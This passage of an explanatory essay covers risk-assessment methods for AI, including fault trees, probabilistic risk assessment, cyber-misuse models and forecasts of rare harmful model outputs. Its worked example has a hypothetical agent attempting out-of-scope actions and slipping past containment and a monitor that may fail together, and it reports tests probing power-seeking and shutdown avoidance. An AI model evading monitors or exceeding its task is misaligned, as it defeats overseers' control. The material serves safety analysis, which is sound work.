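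Khlaaf proposes first narrowing the search by using the "operational design domain", a concept from automated driving. Engineers use it to specify the conditions in which a car's software should work, such as types of road and weather. An assessor of AI would likewise divide the system's operating conditions into categories and use them to look for situations in which the system could misbehave or leave its intended range. For the benefit agency, the categories might include the type of claim and the language of the application.

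PRA for AI, a framework for probabilistic risk assessment, also starts from ready-made categories, which cover what AI systems can do and affect. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to assess without such limits. The proposal dates from March 2023 but appeared on a preprint server only in June 2026. It is a position paper and does not test the categories against another method.

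### Judging whether a list is complete

An analyst can easily check an STPA table for blanks, because every order needs an entry for each of the four ways it could become unsafe, or a reason why one does not apply. But a full table covers only what is in the diagram. In the coding example, somebody has to maintain the list of harmless commands. If the analyst leaves that person out of the diagram, the table will look complete even though it has no row for a bad update to the list.

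Two competent teams can also draw different diagrams. Mylius and Carlucci and colleagues both studied AI agents working inside AI companies. Mylius listed 14 people, teams and technical elements and concentrated on code theft. Carlucci and colleagues used three controllers and concentrated on losing control of the company's software. Both analyses included a shutdown that comes too late. Mylius attributed it to commercial pressure and a lack of authority, and Carlucci and colleagues attributed it to slow procedures and delayed information. A company that relied on only one analysis might fix only some of the causes.

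Carlucci and colleagues expect such differences and call their own results "one defensible application of each method". Rismani and colleagues recommend using several analysts, with different backgrounds if possible, and comparing their lists.

The overlap between two teams' lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found half of all the hazards, there are about 50 in total, and because the two teams have found 35 between them, about 15 are still undiscovered.

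This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will probably find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones. That increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

Teams that use the same AI model to draft their lists are even less independent. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate candidate scenarios, and they warn that this can skew which ones an analyst considers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis and identifies further problems, such as someone tampering with a system's description to steer the analysis, or the tool emailing a report with unresolved errors.

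Companies also have to decide how much time to spend on the analysis. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time on STPA for five months. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Thomas also co-wrote the account of this pilot, so it is not independent evidence for the method. Still, it suggests that a small team can find defects that matter without analysing everything, especially if it starts with the worst losses.

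Even a thorough list of an AI system's hazards is provisional. A chemical plant gets a new pipe only when somebody builds one, whereas an AI agent may write a new program or connect to a new service during an ordinary working day. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release, and argues that developers should work on hazards from the start of development until they retire the system.

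A company can decide in advance what will make it reopen the list, such as a new model, a new tool, a new group of users or an unforeseen incident. If the company in the example lets its coding agent send email, confidential code can leave by a route that was not in the original diagram, and none of the three requirements would stop it.

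## Working out accident sequences and their probabilities

If the company gives its coding agent access to email, an analyst can add "confidential code leaves by email" to the list of hazards, but the list doesn't show whether to expect this once a week or once a century. When there is no record of how often an accident happens, engineers can break it into steps, give each step a probability and combine the probabilities. This is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and nuclear engineers built it around two diagrams.

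### Fault trees and event trees

In a fault tree, the failure that the engineer wants to prevent, such as the loss of a reactor's emergency cooling, stands at the top, and its causes meet at "gates" below it. At an AND gate, the failure above happens only if every cause below it happens. At an OR gate, one cause is enough. For two causes, A and B, the formulas are:

- **AND:** P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)
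- **OR:** P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

"P(B given A)" means the probability of B when A has happened. If A and B are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely, P(B given A) equals P(B), and the AND formula simplifies to P(A) × P(B). The OR formula subtracts the probability that both happen, which would otherwise be counted twice.

Suppose the cooling system has two pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 100, and a single electricity supply, which fails 1 time in 1,000. (These numbers are invented, as are those about the agent below.) The system fails if both pumps fail or if the electricity fails. If the pumps fail independently, the AND gate gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. The OR gate then gives about 11 in 10,000 for the whole system, of which the electricity supply accounts for 10. A third pump would reduce the total only to about 10 in 10,000,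 whereas a second, independent electricity supply would reduce it to about 1 in 10,000.

Engineers call the smallest combinations of failures that can cause the accident "minimal cut sets". This system has two: failure of the electricity supply alone, and failure of both pumps together. An engineer can see from this list that the electricity supply is the weak point before estimating any probabilities.

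An event tree starts with an initiating event, here a burst cooling pipe, and splits at each safeguard that follows. Suppose the pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails with the probability just calculated, and the containment building then leaks in 1 of 10 cases. Multiplying the yearly frequency of the burst by the two probabilities gives the frequency with which radioactive material escapes by this route, about 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.1 = 0.00000011 times a year, or once in nine million years.

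An event tree needs a probability at every split, and a fault tree for the safeguard at that split can supply it. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 combined the two on a large scale, although reviewers later criticised its treatment of uncertainty. Analysts then repeat the process for every initiating event and add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in the same outcome, as described in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2016 background paper *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. The last of the five steps outlined in the National Research Council's *Uses of Risk Analysis to Achieve Balanced Safety in Building Design* (1991) is to calculate a range for each result.

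The Nuclear Regulatory Commission divides the work into three levels. Level 1 estimates the likelihood of damage to the reactor core, Level 2 how much radioactive material would escape and how quickly, and Level 3 the illness and economic loss that would follow. Uncertainty grows from level to level. Engineers understand a reactor's safety systems well, but the number of people who fall ill depends on hard-to-predict conditions like the wind. With AI, the uncertainty is already large at Level 1, because nobody understands the inside of a language model as well as engineers understand a reactor's safety systems.

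### An agent behind two safeguards

Suppose a company runs an AI agent a million times a day. The agent works inside a restricted environment, the containment, and a separate program monitors what it does. In 1 of 10,000 runs the agent attempts something outside its task. The containment fails to block 1 in 100 of these attempts, and the monitor misses 1 in 10. An accident happens only if the agent makes the attempt, the containment fails and the monitor misses it. If the failures are independent, the probability per run is:

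1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000

One in ten million sounds safe, but at a million runs a day it means an accident every ten days on average.

The calculation uses the monitor's miss rate for all attempts. The rate that matters is the one for attempts that have already got past the containment, and it may be higher. If the monitor misses half of those, accidents are five times as frequent:

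| Average per day | Monitor misses 1 in 10 after containment fails | Monitor misses half after containment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts that get past the containment | 1 | 1 |
| Caught by the monitor | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Accidents | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average time between accidents | 10 days | 2 days |

An ordinary test of the monitor might not reveal the difference. Only one of the 100 attempts a day gets past the containment, so the monitor could miss about 10 in 100 overall in both columns. It could even miss every attempt that gets past the containment, which would mean an accident every day, and still have an overall miss rate of 10%.

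Safeguards often fail together because they share something, which is known as common-cause failure. Suppose one settings file controls both the containment and the monitor. A mistake in the file opens a gap in the containment and also stops the monitor from watching that gap. Let *c* be the share of containment failures that come from such mistakes. The monitor misses all of these and a tenth of the others, so its miss rate after a containment failure is:

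*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1

This reaches 50% when *c* is 4/9, or about 44%. Reliability engineers use a similar share, called the beta factor, for sets of identical parts such as the two pumps.

The size of *c* changes what the company should fix. If the company improves the monitor so that its ordinary miss rate falls from 10% to 5%, accidents fall only from 0.5 to 0.47 a day, because the settings file causes most of them. If it gives the monitor a separate settings file, accidents fall to 0.1 a day. An analyst who drew a fault tree for each safeguard and traced the causes far enough would find the same settings file in both trees.

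The agent can also be a common cause of failure. An agent clever enough to find a hole in the containment may also be clever enough to hide from the monitor. As Jackson and colleagues point out, AI capabilities tend to improve together, and a model good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. If a new model doubles both the containment's failure rate and the monitor's miss rate, accidents become four times as frequent even if the agent makes the same number of attempts.

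### PRA for AI

In a power grid, engineers can list the generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each fails and combine the figures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can do this with a neural network, because it doesn't divide into parts with known functions. A developer may also retrain it, and it may fail in ways that nobody had included in a diagram. The paper compares the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

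Their framework, PRA for AI, therefore starts from "aspects" of the system, in four groups. The examples here apply them to the coding agent:

| Group | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Write and run scripts |
| Domain knowledge | What it knows about a subject | How customer databases work |
| Affordances | What its surroundings allow it to do | Send email, change live records |
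| Impact domains | What it could affect | Customers' privacy |

Assessors consider each aspect, how it combines with others and whether the harm could still happen without it. They look at incompetence as well as competence, since the coding agent might delete customer records because it is skilled enough to get around a permission or because it misreads a folder name.

Assessors then trace pathways in both directions. Working forward, an assessor might start from an AI agent's access to email and arrive at a leak of customer data. Working backward, the assessor starts from the leak and looks for everything that could cause it. This might reveal another route, such as the agent including customer data in a software package that the company publishes.

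For each pathway, the assessor chooses a band for likelihood and another for severity instead of a precise figure. The bands are wide, on the scale of orders of magnitude. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the resulting matrix, which has ten risk levels and covers harms from marginal to globally catastrophic. They also quote the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for likelihood:

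P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

The probability of harm given misuse accounts for the dependence between the two, provided the assessor estimates it for cases of misuse and doesn't borrow a figure from elsewhere. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card. The assessor also records the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate so others can challenge them.

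Bands are more honest than precise guesses, but they widen quickly when multiplied. Suppose the company knows each figure for its agent only to within a factor of ten:

- The agent makes an out-of-scope attempt in between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 runs.
- The containment fails in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of those attempts.
- The monitor misses between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

At a million runs a day, that gives a range from one accident every 27 years to one every ten days. A company that could tolerate an accident a day would know that the risk was acceptable, but one that could tolerate at most one a year would not, because its limit falls within the range. If the band for the monitor comes from tests on all attempts, even this wide range leaves out the case in which accidents happen every two days.

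Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to cover the whole range of possible harms, not just the ones people already talk about. Murray and colleagues call the result systematic but warn that the choice of scenarios could be overwhelming. They are promoting their own method, but their concern is reasonable because every aspect can combine with every other.

### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

Murray and most of his co-authors work at SaferAI, a research organisation that models fewer scenarios in more detail. Its method has six steps:

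1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each one into quantities that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as test scores.
5. Estimate the "uplift", or how much an AI system with a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine everything in a simulation.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. In every case they calculated the expected loss per year as:

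number of attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers published one baseline in full, for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. In these attacks, criminals steal a company's data, lock its computers and demand a ransom. They assumed that ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, that 6.4% of attacks succeed, and that each successful attack does about $0.8 million in damage. That comes to 128 successful attacks and a loss of about $102 million a year.

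The success rate is the product of the probabilities of succeeding at each step, such as breaking in, gaining wider permissions and moving to other machines. The steps combine as in an AND gate because the attacker has to succeed at all of them. Where any one of several techniques would be enough for a step, the researchers can use the OR formula.

They also compared the baseline with outside data. In their model, the ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all the roughly 3,000 people in this line of crime earned as much per person, the total would be $600 million, not far from the $813 million that the research firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. The comparison shows only that the baseline is not absurd, because it assumes that all these criminals earn about the same.

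To estimate the uplift, the researchers used two tests of hacking skill. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The researchers compared AI that matched the best published scores as of October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, with a hypothetical system that could solve even the hardest tasks. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the uplift for the ransomware scenario, and a language model simulating several experts estimated it for all nine scenarios.

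A computer then drew a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, multiplied the values and repeated this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The table gives the results for the ransomware scenario, based on the language model's estimates. Each cell has the most likely value, followed by the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which contains the middle 90% of the results.

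| | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attacks per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Total loss per year | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The most likely loss nearly doubles between the two levels of AI, but the ranges overlap almost completely. For the AI of 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom.

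The $103 million figure and the baseline of $102 million were calculated differently, so their closeness does not show that the AI of 2025 made no difference. The baseline comes from multiplying best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, and these can differ widely even with identical inputs. For the attack with 2025 AI, multiplying the most likely values for all the steps gives a chance of success of about 3.7%, but the most common result in the simulation was 1.6%. The simulated result can be lower because a low value at any one step is enough to make the whole product low.

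Murray and colleagues compared the average simulated loss with AI to the average without it. By that measure, the AI of 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. The increase came mainly from more attackers in some scenarios, and from more successful or more damaging attacks in others.

The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' reasoning was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and Murray and colleagues note that this alone can lower the average. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI reduced the risk.

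For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates led to much larger increases in risk than the language model's, in some cases more than ten times as large. The totals in the table would have been far higher with the human estimates.

Several simplifications also bias the results. The models leave out new defences and assume that attackers can use the AI without restrictions, which makes the estimates too high. But the experts gave ranges for averages and may not have allowed enough for rare, enormous losses, which would make the estimates too low. The true risk could therefore be higher or lower than the totals. A regulator also can't add up the nine scenarios to get the overall risk from cyber attacks, because each is deliberately narrow. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

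Because the method links its estimates to test scores, an assessor can get an estimate for a newer AI system by entering its score, without asking the experts again. This works only up to the hardest task in the test. Two systems that can both solve that task get the same estimate, even if one is much more capable.

### Putting dependence into the model

SaferAI's models allow for some dependence between steps. The researchers asked for the probability of each step given that the attacker had completed the one before. They also took all the values in each round of the simulation from the same expert, so an expert who expected large effects throughout produced a high risk estimate for that round. According to Touzet and colleagues, published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events.

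Estimating the relationships between a model's quantities can be impractical because there are so many pairs to consider. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45. The experts in the ransomware study spent weeks just estimating ten quantities for each level of AI. Asking them about 45 relationships as well would hardly have been possible. Jackson and colleagues add that estimating the relationships can introduce so much new uncertainty that it defeats the purpose.

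A Bayesian network reduces the work by including only the relationships that the modeller thinks are causal. It consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each effect that gives its probabilities under every combination of its causes. SaferAI's models are technically Bayesian networks too, but each follows a single type of attack. Jackson and a different group of co-authors proposed a network for the wider system, including the defences, to estimate the probability that a cyber threat involving AI crosses a limit at which a regulator would require an audit or halt a release.

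For the agent, the modeller could add the shared settings file as a cause, with arrows to the containment and the monitor. Suppose the file is wrong for 0.44% of attempts, and both safeguards fail whenever it is wrong. When the file is right, the containment fails for 0.56% of attempts and the monitor misses 1 in 10. The containment still fails about 1 time in 100 overall, and the network gives the correct total of 0.5 accidents a day.

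It also helps engineers reason back from a failure to its possible cause. When an engineer learns that the containment has failed, the probability that the settings file is wrong rises from 0.44% to 44%. The engineer should therefore check the monitor immediately, even if it seems to be working. An engineer who had only a single accident rate, calculated by multiplying probabilities, would not know to do this.

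An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs a table with 8 rows, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. The arrows in a standard Bayesian network also can't lead back to where they started, so the network can't directly show attackers changing their tactics when a company improves its defences, and the company responding again. A modeller can get around this by copying the network for each week and drawing arrows from one week's defences to the next week's attacks. Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible but say that it adds many more quantities to estimate. The alternative is to keep the model simple and replace it often.

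Most experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop expected the field to need several models. Two models might give different estimates of the annual loss but point to the same safeguard as the most helpful, and a company could act on that shared result. It would be weaker evidence if both models relied on the same test scores or experts. The comparison of these methods calls for similar caution, because Wisakanto and several SaferAI researchers were among Jackson's co-authors. So far, the people who designed the methods have done much of the work of assessing them.

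### Sequences that nobody thought of

All of these calculations add up only the listed sequences, so a missing sequence counts as zero. If an analyst drew a tree for leaks of confidential code before the coding agent had email, the tree's total would be wrong from the day the company connected the agent to email. This is the main objection to using PRA for general-purpose AI, and it is why Jackson and colleagues warn against copying the classical methods.

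The problem is particularly clear in SaferAI's method, which starts from a baseline and estimates how much AI would change it. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If this never happens without AI, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. The modeller would have to invent the number of attackers. A completely new kind of attack would not be in the model.

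Workshop participants suggested that many current models therefore give a lower bound on the risk. Such models would be better for showing that a risk is too high than for showing that it is low enough. But the lower bound holds only if the estimates for the listed sequences are not too high, and SaferAI's assumption that defenders don't respond could easily inflate them.

The aspects in PRA for AI should help assessors miss fewer risks, but Wisakanto and colleagues accept that some will remain unforeseen and recommend making ample allowance for them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, nuclear regulators similarly require a safety margin large enough to cover the uncertainty, or improve the model so that a smaller margin is enough. For AI, it is hard to say how large the margin should be when the main concern is accident sequences that the assessment has missed.

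Murray and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues both make a more modest case for these models. They argue that building a model is useful even before anyone can trust its numbers, because it forces people to state their assumptions. All three figures for the agent looked reasonable until the analyst wrote "given that the containment has failed" next to the monitor's miss rate, which made it clear that the company had measured something else.

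Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and actual losses don't change, its builders know they have to revise it.

I find no flaw in that defence, but it supports only some of the uses the same researchers have in mind.

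They also want regulators to compare the results with fixed limits, as in aviation. US rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If the top of an estimated range is 200 times the bottom, regulators can tell whether the risk is below the limit only if the limit lies well outside the range.

Choosing between safeguards takes much less precision. In the agent example, giving the monitor its own settings file prevents more accidents than halving its ordinary miss rate if the shared file causes more than about 5% of containment failures. The company can therefore choose between these two safeguards without knowing whether the true share is 20% or 60%.

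A company may prefer not to rely on probabilities for the worst outcomes. Touzet and colleagues reviewed five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They add that these guarantees are hard to give for AI models because nobody can fully inspect how the models work. The company can still put firm limits around the model, such as by removing the agent's permission to delete live records.

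Where the agent has to keep a dangerous permission, the company can measure how often the monitor misses out-of-scope actions when the containment has failed. Engineers can switch off the containment in a test copy of the system, stage 20 out-of-scope actions and count how many the monitor misses. A monitor that misses 1 in 10 would miss two on average, and one that misses half would miss ten. To include common causes, they should also repeat the test with faults that open the containment in practice, such as a wrong settings file, because such a fault might also impair the monitor, which simply switching off the containment might not reveal.

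## Estimating the frequency of rare events from records

When a process has run for years, an assessor can estimate how often accidents happen by counting past ones instead of working out the frequency step by step. But the average gap between the worst events is often longer than the record. For example, a river town might have 50 years of gauge readings and want to know how high to build a levee to hold back a flood that comes once a century on average.

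### Floods larger than any on record

The town's hydrologist fits a curve to 50 numbers, the highest water level from each year. Daily readings would provide many more numbers, but a single flood lasts for days and would be counted several times.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect that such a curve also describes levels the river has not yet reached. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of curve, whatever the individual values look like. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the probability that a year's highest level stays below *x* is:

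F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β))

Here μ is the most common annual maximum, and β describes how widely the maxima spread. The 100-year level is the one that the river exceeds with a probability of 1 in 100 in any year. If the town's readings give μ = 3.0 metres and β = 0.5 metres (invented figures), the curve gives these levels:

| Return period | Chance in any year | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 4.13 m |
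| 100 years | 1% | 5.30 m |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 6.45 m |

Each tenfold increase in the return period adds about 1.15 metres. The hydrologist can use this pattern to estimate water levels for return periods longer than the record, but the river may not follow the curve. Once the water spills over a wide plain, for example, it may rise much more slowly.

Agencies don't all use the same curve. The US Geological Survey (USGS) fits a log-Pearson Type III curve to the logarithms of yearly peak flows, and its PeakFQ program reports flows for return periods of 2 to 500 years. According to the USGS's *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency*, the United States has had published guidelines since 1967. Many levels of government and private companies manage the same water, so they need comparable estimates.

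Even with a shared method, the town can get a poor estimate if its record is unrepresentative. About 61% of 50-year records contain no 100-year flood, and about 10% contain a 500-year flood, which can pull the whole curve upwards. Hydrologists therefore look for evidence from before the gauge existed. *USGS Publishes Bulletin 17C*, a notice from the US association of floodplain managers (ASFPM), describes how the current guidelines use historical accounts, traces of ancient floods and botanical evidence. This evidence often gives only a range or a limit, such as "the water stayed below the church door", but the current method can combine it with exact readings.

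The term "100-year flood" also misleads people into thinking that they have a century to prepare. If the chance is 1/T in every year and the years are independent, the probability of at least one such flood in *n* years is:

1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, so the chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. Over a century the chance is 63%, so more than a third of centuries pass without one.

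### Small earthquakes and large ones

Seismologists can learn about large earthquakes by counting small ones. The Gutenberg–Richter law, named after two seismologists, relates the yearly number N of earthquakes of at least magnitude M to the magnitude:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

The value of *a* depends on how active the region is, and *b* is often close to 1, which means earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. If a region has 100 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more and *b* = 1, it should have ten a year of magnitude 5 or more, one a year of magnitude 6 or more, and one a century of magnitude 8 or more.

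A small error in *b* matters more the further the formula is extrapolated. If *b* is really 0.9, the magnitude 8 earthquake comes every 40 years instead of every 100. The formula also has no upper limit on magnitude, so it gives a frequency for magnitude 8 even where no fault is long enough to produce such an earthquake.

Size-frequency laws work when the same process produces both small and large events, which an assessor of AI can't assume. A thousand rude replies from a chatbot may not help estimate how often it will leak confidential code, and there is no scale of magnitude for comparing the two.

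### From a small test to millions of queries

The formula for floods also applies to queries to an AI system. Suppose a system fails seriously in 1 of 10 million queries and receives a million queries a day. In 30 days it receives 30 million queries and fails three times on average. The probability of at least one failure in that period is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^30,000,000, or about 95%. A test with 10,000 queries before release would have had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a failure.

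In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to get more information from a small test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its "elicitation probability". Even in a test with no failures, some queries will have come closer to producing one than others. Researchers can use elicitation probability to measure how close each query came, much as they use magnitude to measure the size of earthquakes.

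Their Gumbel-tail method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test query.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

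An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the highest is 1 in 1,000. In powers of ten, these are 10^−4 and 10^−3. A line through these two points shrinks the exponent by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Worst query out of | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−4, or 1 in 10,000 |
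| 1,000 | 10^−3, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.25, or about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.69, or about 1 in 50 |

The double logarithm keeps the forecast below 100%. If the probability grew tenfold at every step, it would reach 100% at a million queries and then pass it.

Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which developed the models they tested. For each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, they had another model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured how likely the model was to produce one specific harmful sentence.

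The Gumbel-tail forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of the ten highest, missed by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. If the 1.7 average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

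The direction of an error also matters, because underestimating the risk can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the "aggregate risk", the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

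This is the flood formula with a different probability for each query. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed, so a developer can't remove it just by blocking the worst few queries.

Two further experiments came closer to ordinary use. In one, the researchers sampled whole answers from a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and looked for keywords from working instructions. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether some query would succeed in more than half its attempts. In the other, they gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 0.05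 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the error was 0.14 in the cases where a forecast is most useful, which are those where no test prompt had made the bad choice the more likely one.

The forecasts in these experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test. Popular models receive billions of queries, and the researchers lacked the resources to check forecasts at that scale. They expect the trend to continue, but in one application the method tended to overestimate, and by more in forecasts that extended further.

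### Measuring the rare outputs themselves

The method of Jones and colleagues needs an elicitation probability for every test query, and the most direct way to estimate one is to ask the same question thousands of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, began by doing this with 313 harmful questions and five openly available models. When limited to its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. Over 10,000 attempts per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

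Angell and colleagues then reduced the number of attempts with importance sampling, an established statistical technique for rare events. They altered the model's internal signals to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, and sampled from that version. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate for the original is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10,000 attempts on average to see one such answer. In their tests, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

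They also had a model reword each question 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the wording most likely to produce one. A developer who tests one wording therefore learns little about the others.

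Estimates from many wordings worked better. The researchers used 30% of the 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But this was a fairly easy test. Each original question had 25 versions and the split was random, so almost every question probably had versions in both parts, whereas a new user may ask about a subject the test didn't include.

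The technique also requires access to the model's internals, which outside assessors of commercial systems often lack. Another language model classified which answers were harmful, and it may have made mistakes. The experiments tested fairly small models on single questions and did not cover agents.

### What a rising number of incident reports means

After release, an assessor can turn to databases of AI incidents, which rely largely on news coverage. It is tempting to treat a rising line in such a database as a rising risk. But the number of reports depends on three things at once:

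reports = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents that someone reports

An invented example shows how far the line can mislead:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 4 million |
| Incidents per 10,000 uses | 1 | 0.5 |
| Incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Share reported | 10% | 30% |
| Reports | 10 | 60 |

In the benefit agency's example, use quadruples and each use becomes half as dangerous, so incidents double. Reports grow sixfold because the share of incidents reported triples. An assessor who knew only the growth in use and reports could not tell whether each use had become more dangerous. The risk per use would have risen only if the share of incidents reported had grown by less than 50%.

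Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to separate changes in risk from changes in use and reporting. They used methods from disease surveillance, where recorded cases can rise because more people take a test. They corrected the incident counts for late reporting, divided them by a measure of use and adjusted for media attention. They then tried to place each type of incident in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

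The researchers could check the result for self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, listed 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2014 and early 2025. Its monthly counts correlated only weakly (0.12) with the official collision counts. When the researchers assigned phases separately from each record, the two sets of phases agreed in 15% of months, against about 10% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch may come from the subject matter, since news coverage favours serious accidents and the official count includes minor ones.

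Between late 2020 and late 2024, the only period with mileage data, the number of incidents stayed flat while the number per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, not greater danger, accounts for the incidents. Their own statistics leave this uncertain, because random variation would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time if the rate had not changed.

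They recommend that experts who know the technology interpret the data. To show how, they read the incident reports and picked out turning points in use, such as the company Cruise starting its California service in 2022 and withdrawing in 2023. Two of these turning points matched important breaks in the data. But they had already analysed the official figures, so this was not a blind test of what experts could do without those figures.

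Their other case, deepfakes, has no official record to compare with. The researchers estimated use by counting the "stars" that programmers had given to eight deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, and they used Google searches to measure media attention. The adjusted series steps up in March 2022, before the surge in raw reports in 2023, and stays up for the remaining 43 months. The step remained when they changed several settings, but it still depends on the assumption that stars track use. Stars show programmers' interest in a tool and don't measure how many fakes people make with it.

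Choosing the phase also involved judgement. The six-phase rules classified the period since 2022 as "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the risk structurally. Their choice may be right, but a regulator would respond differently to the two labels.

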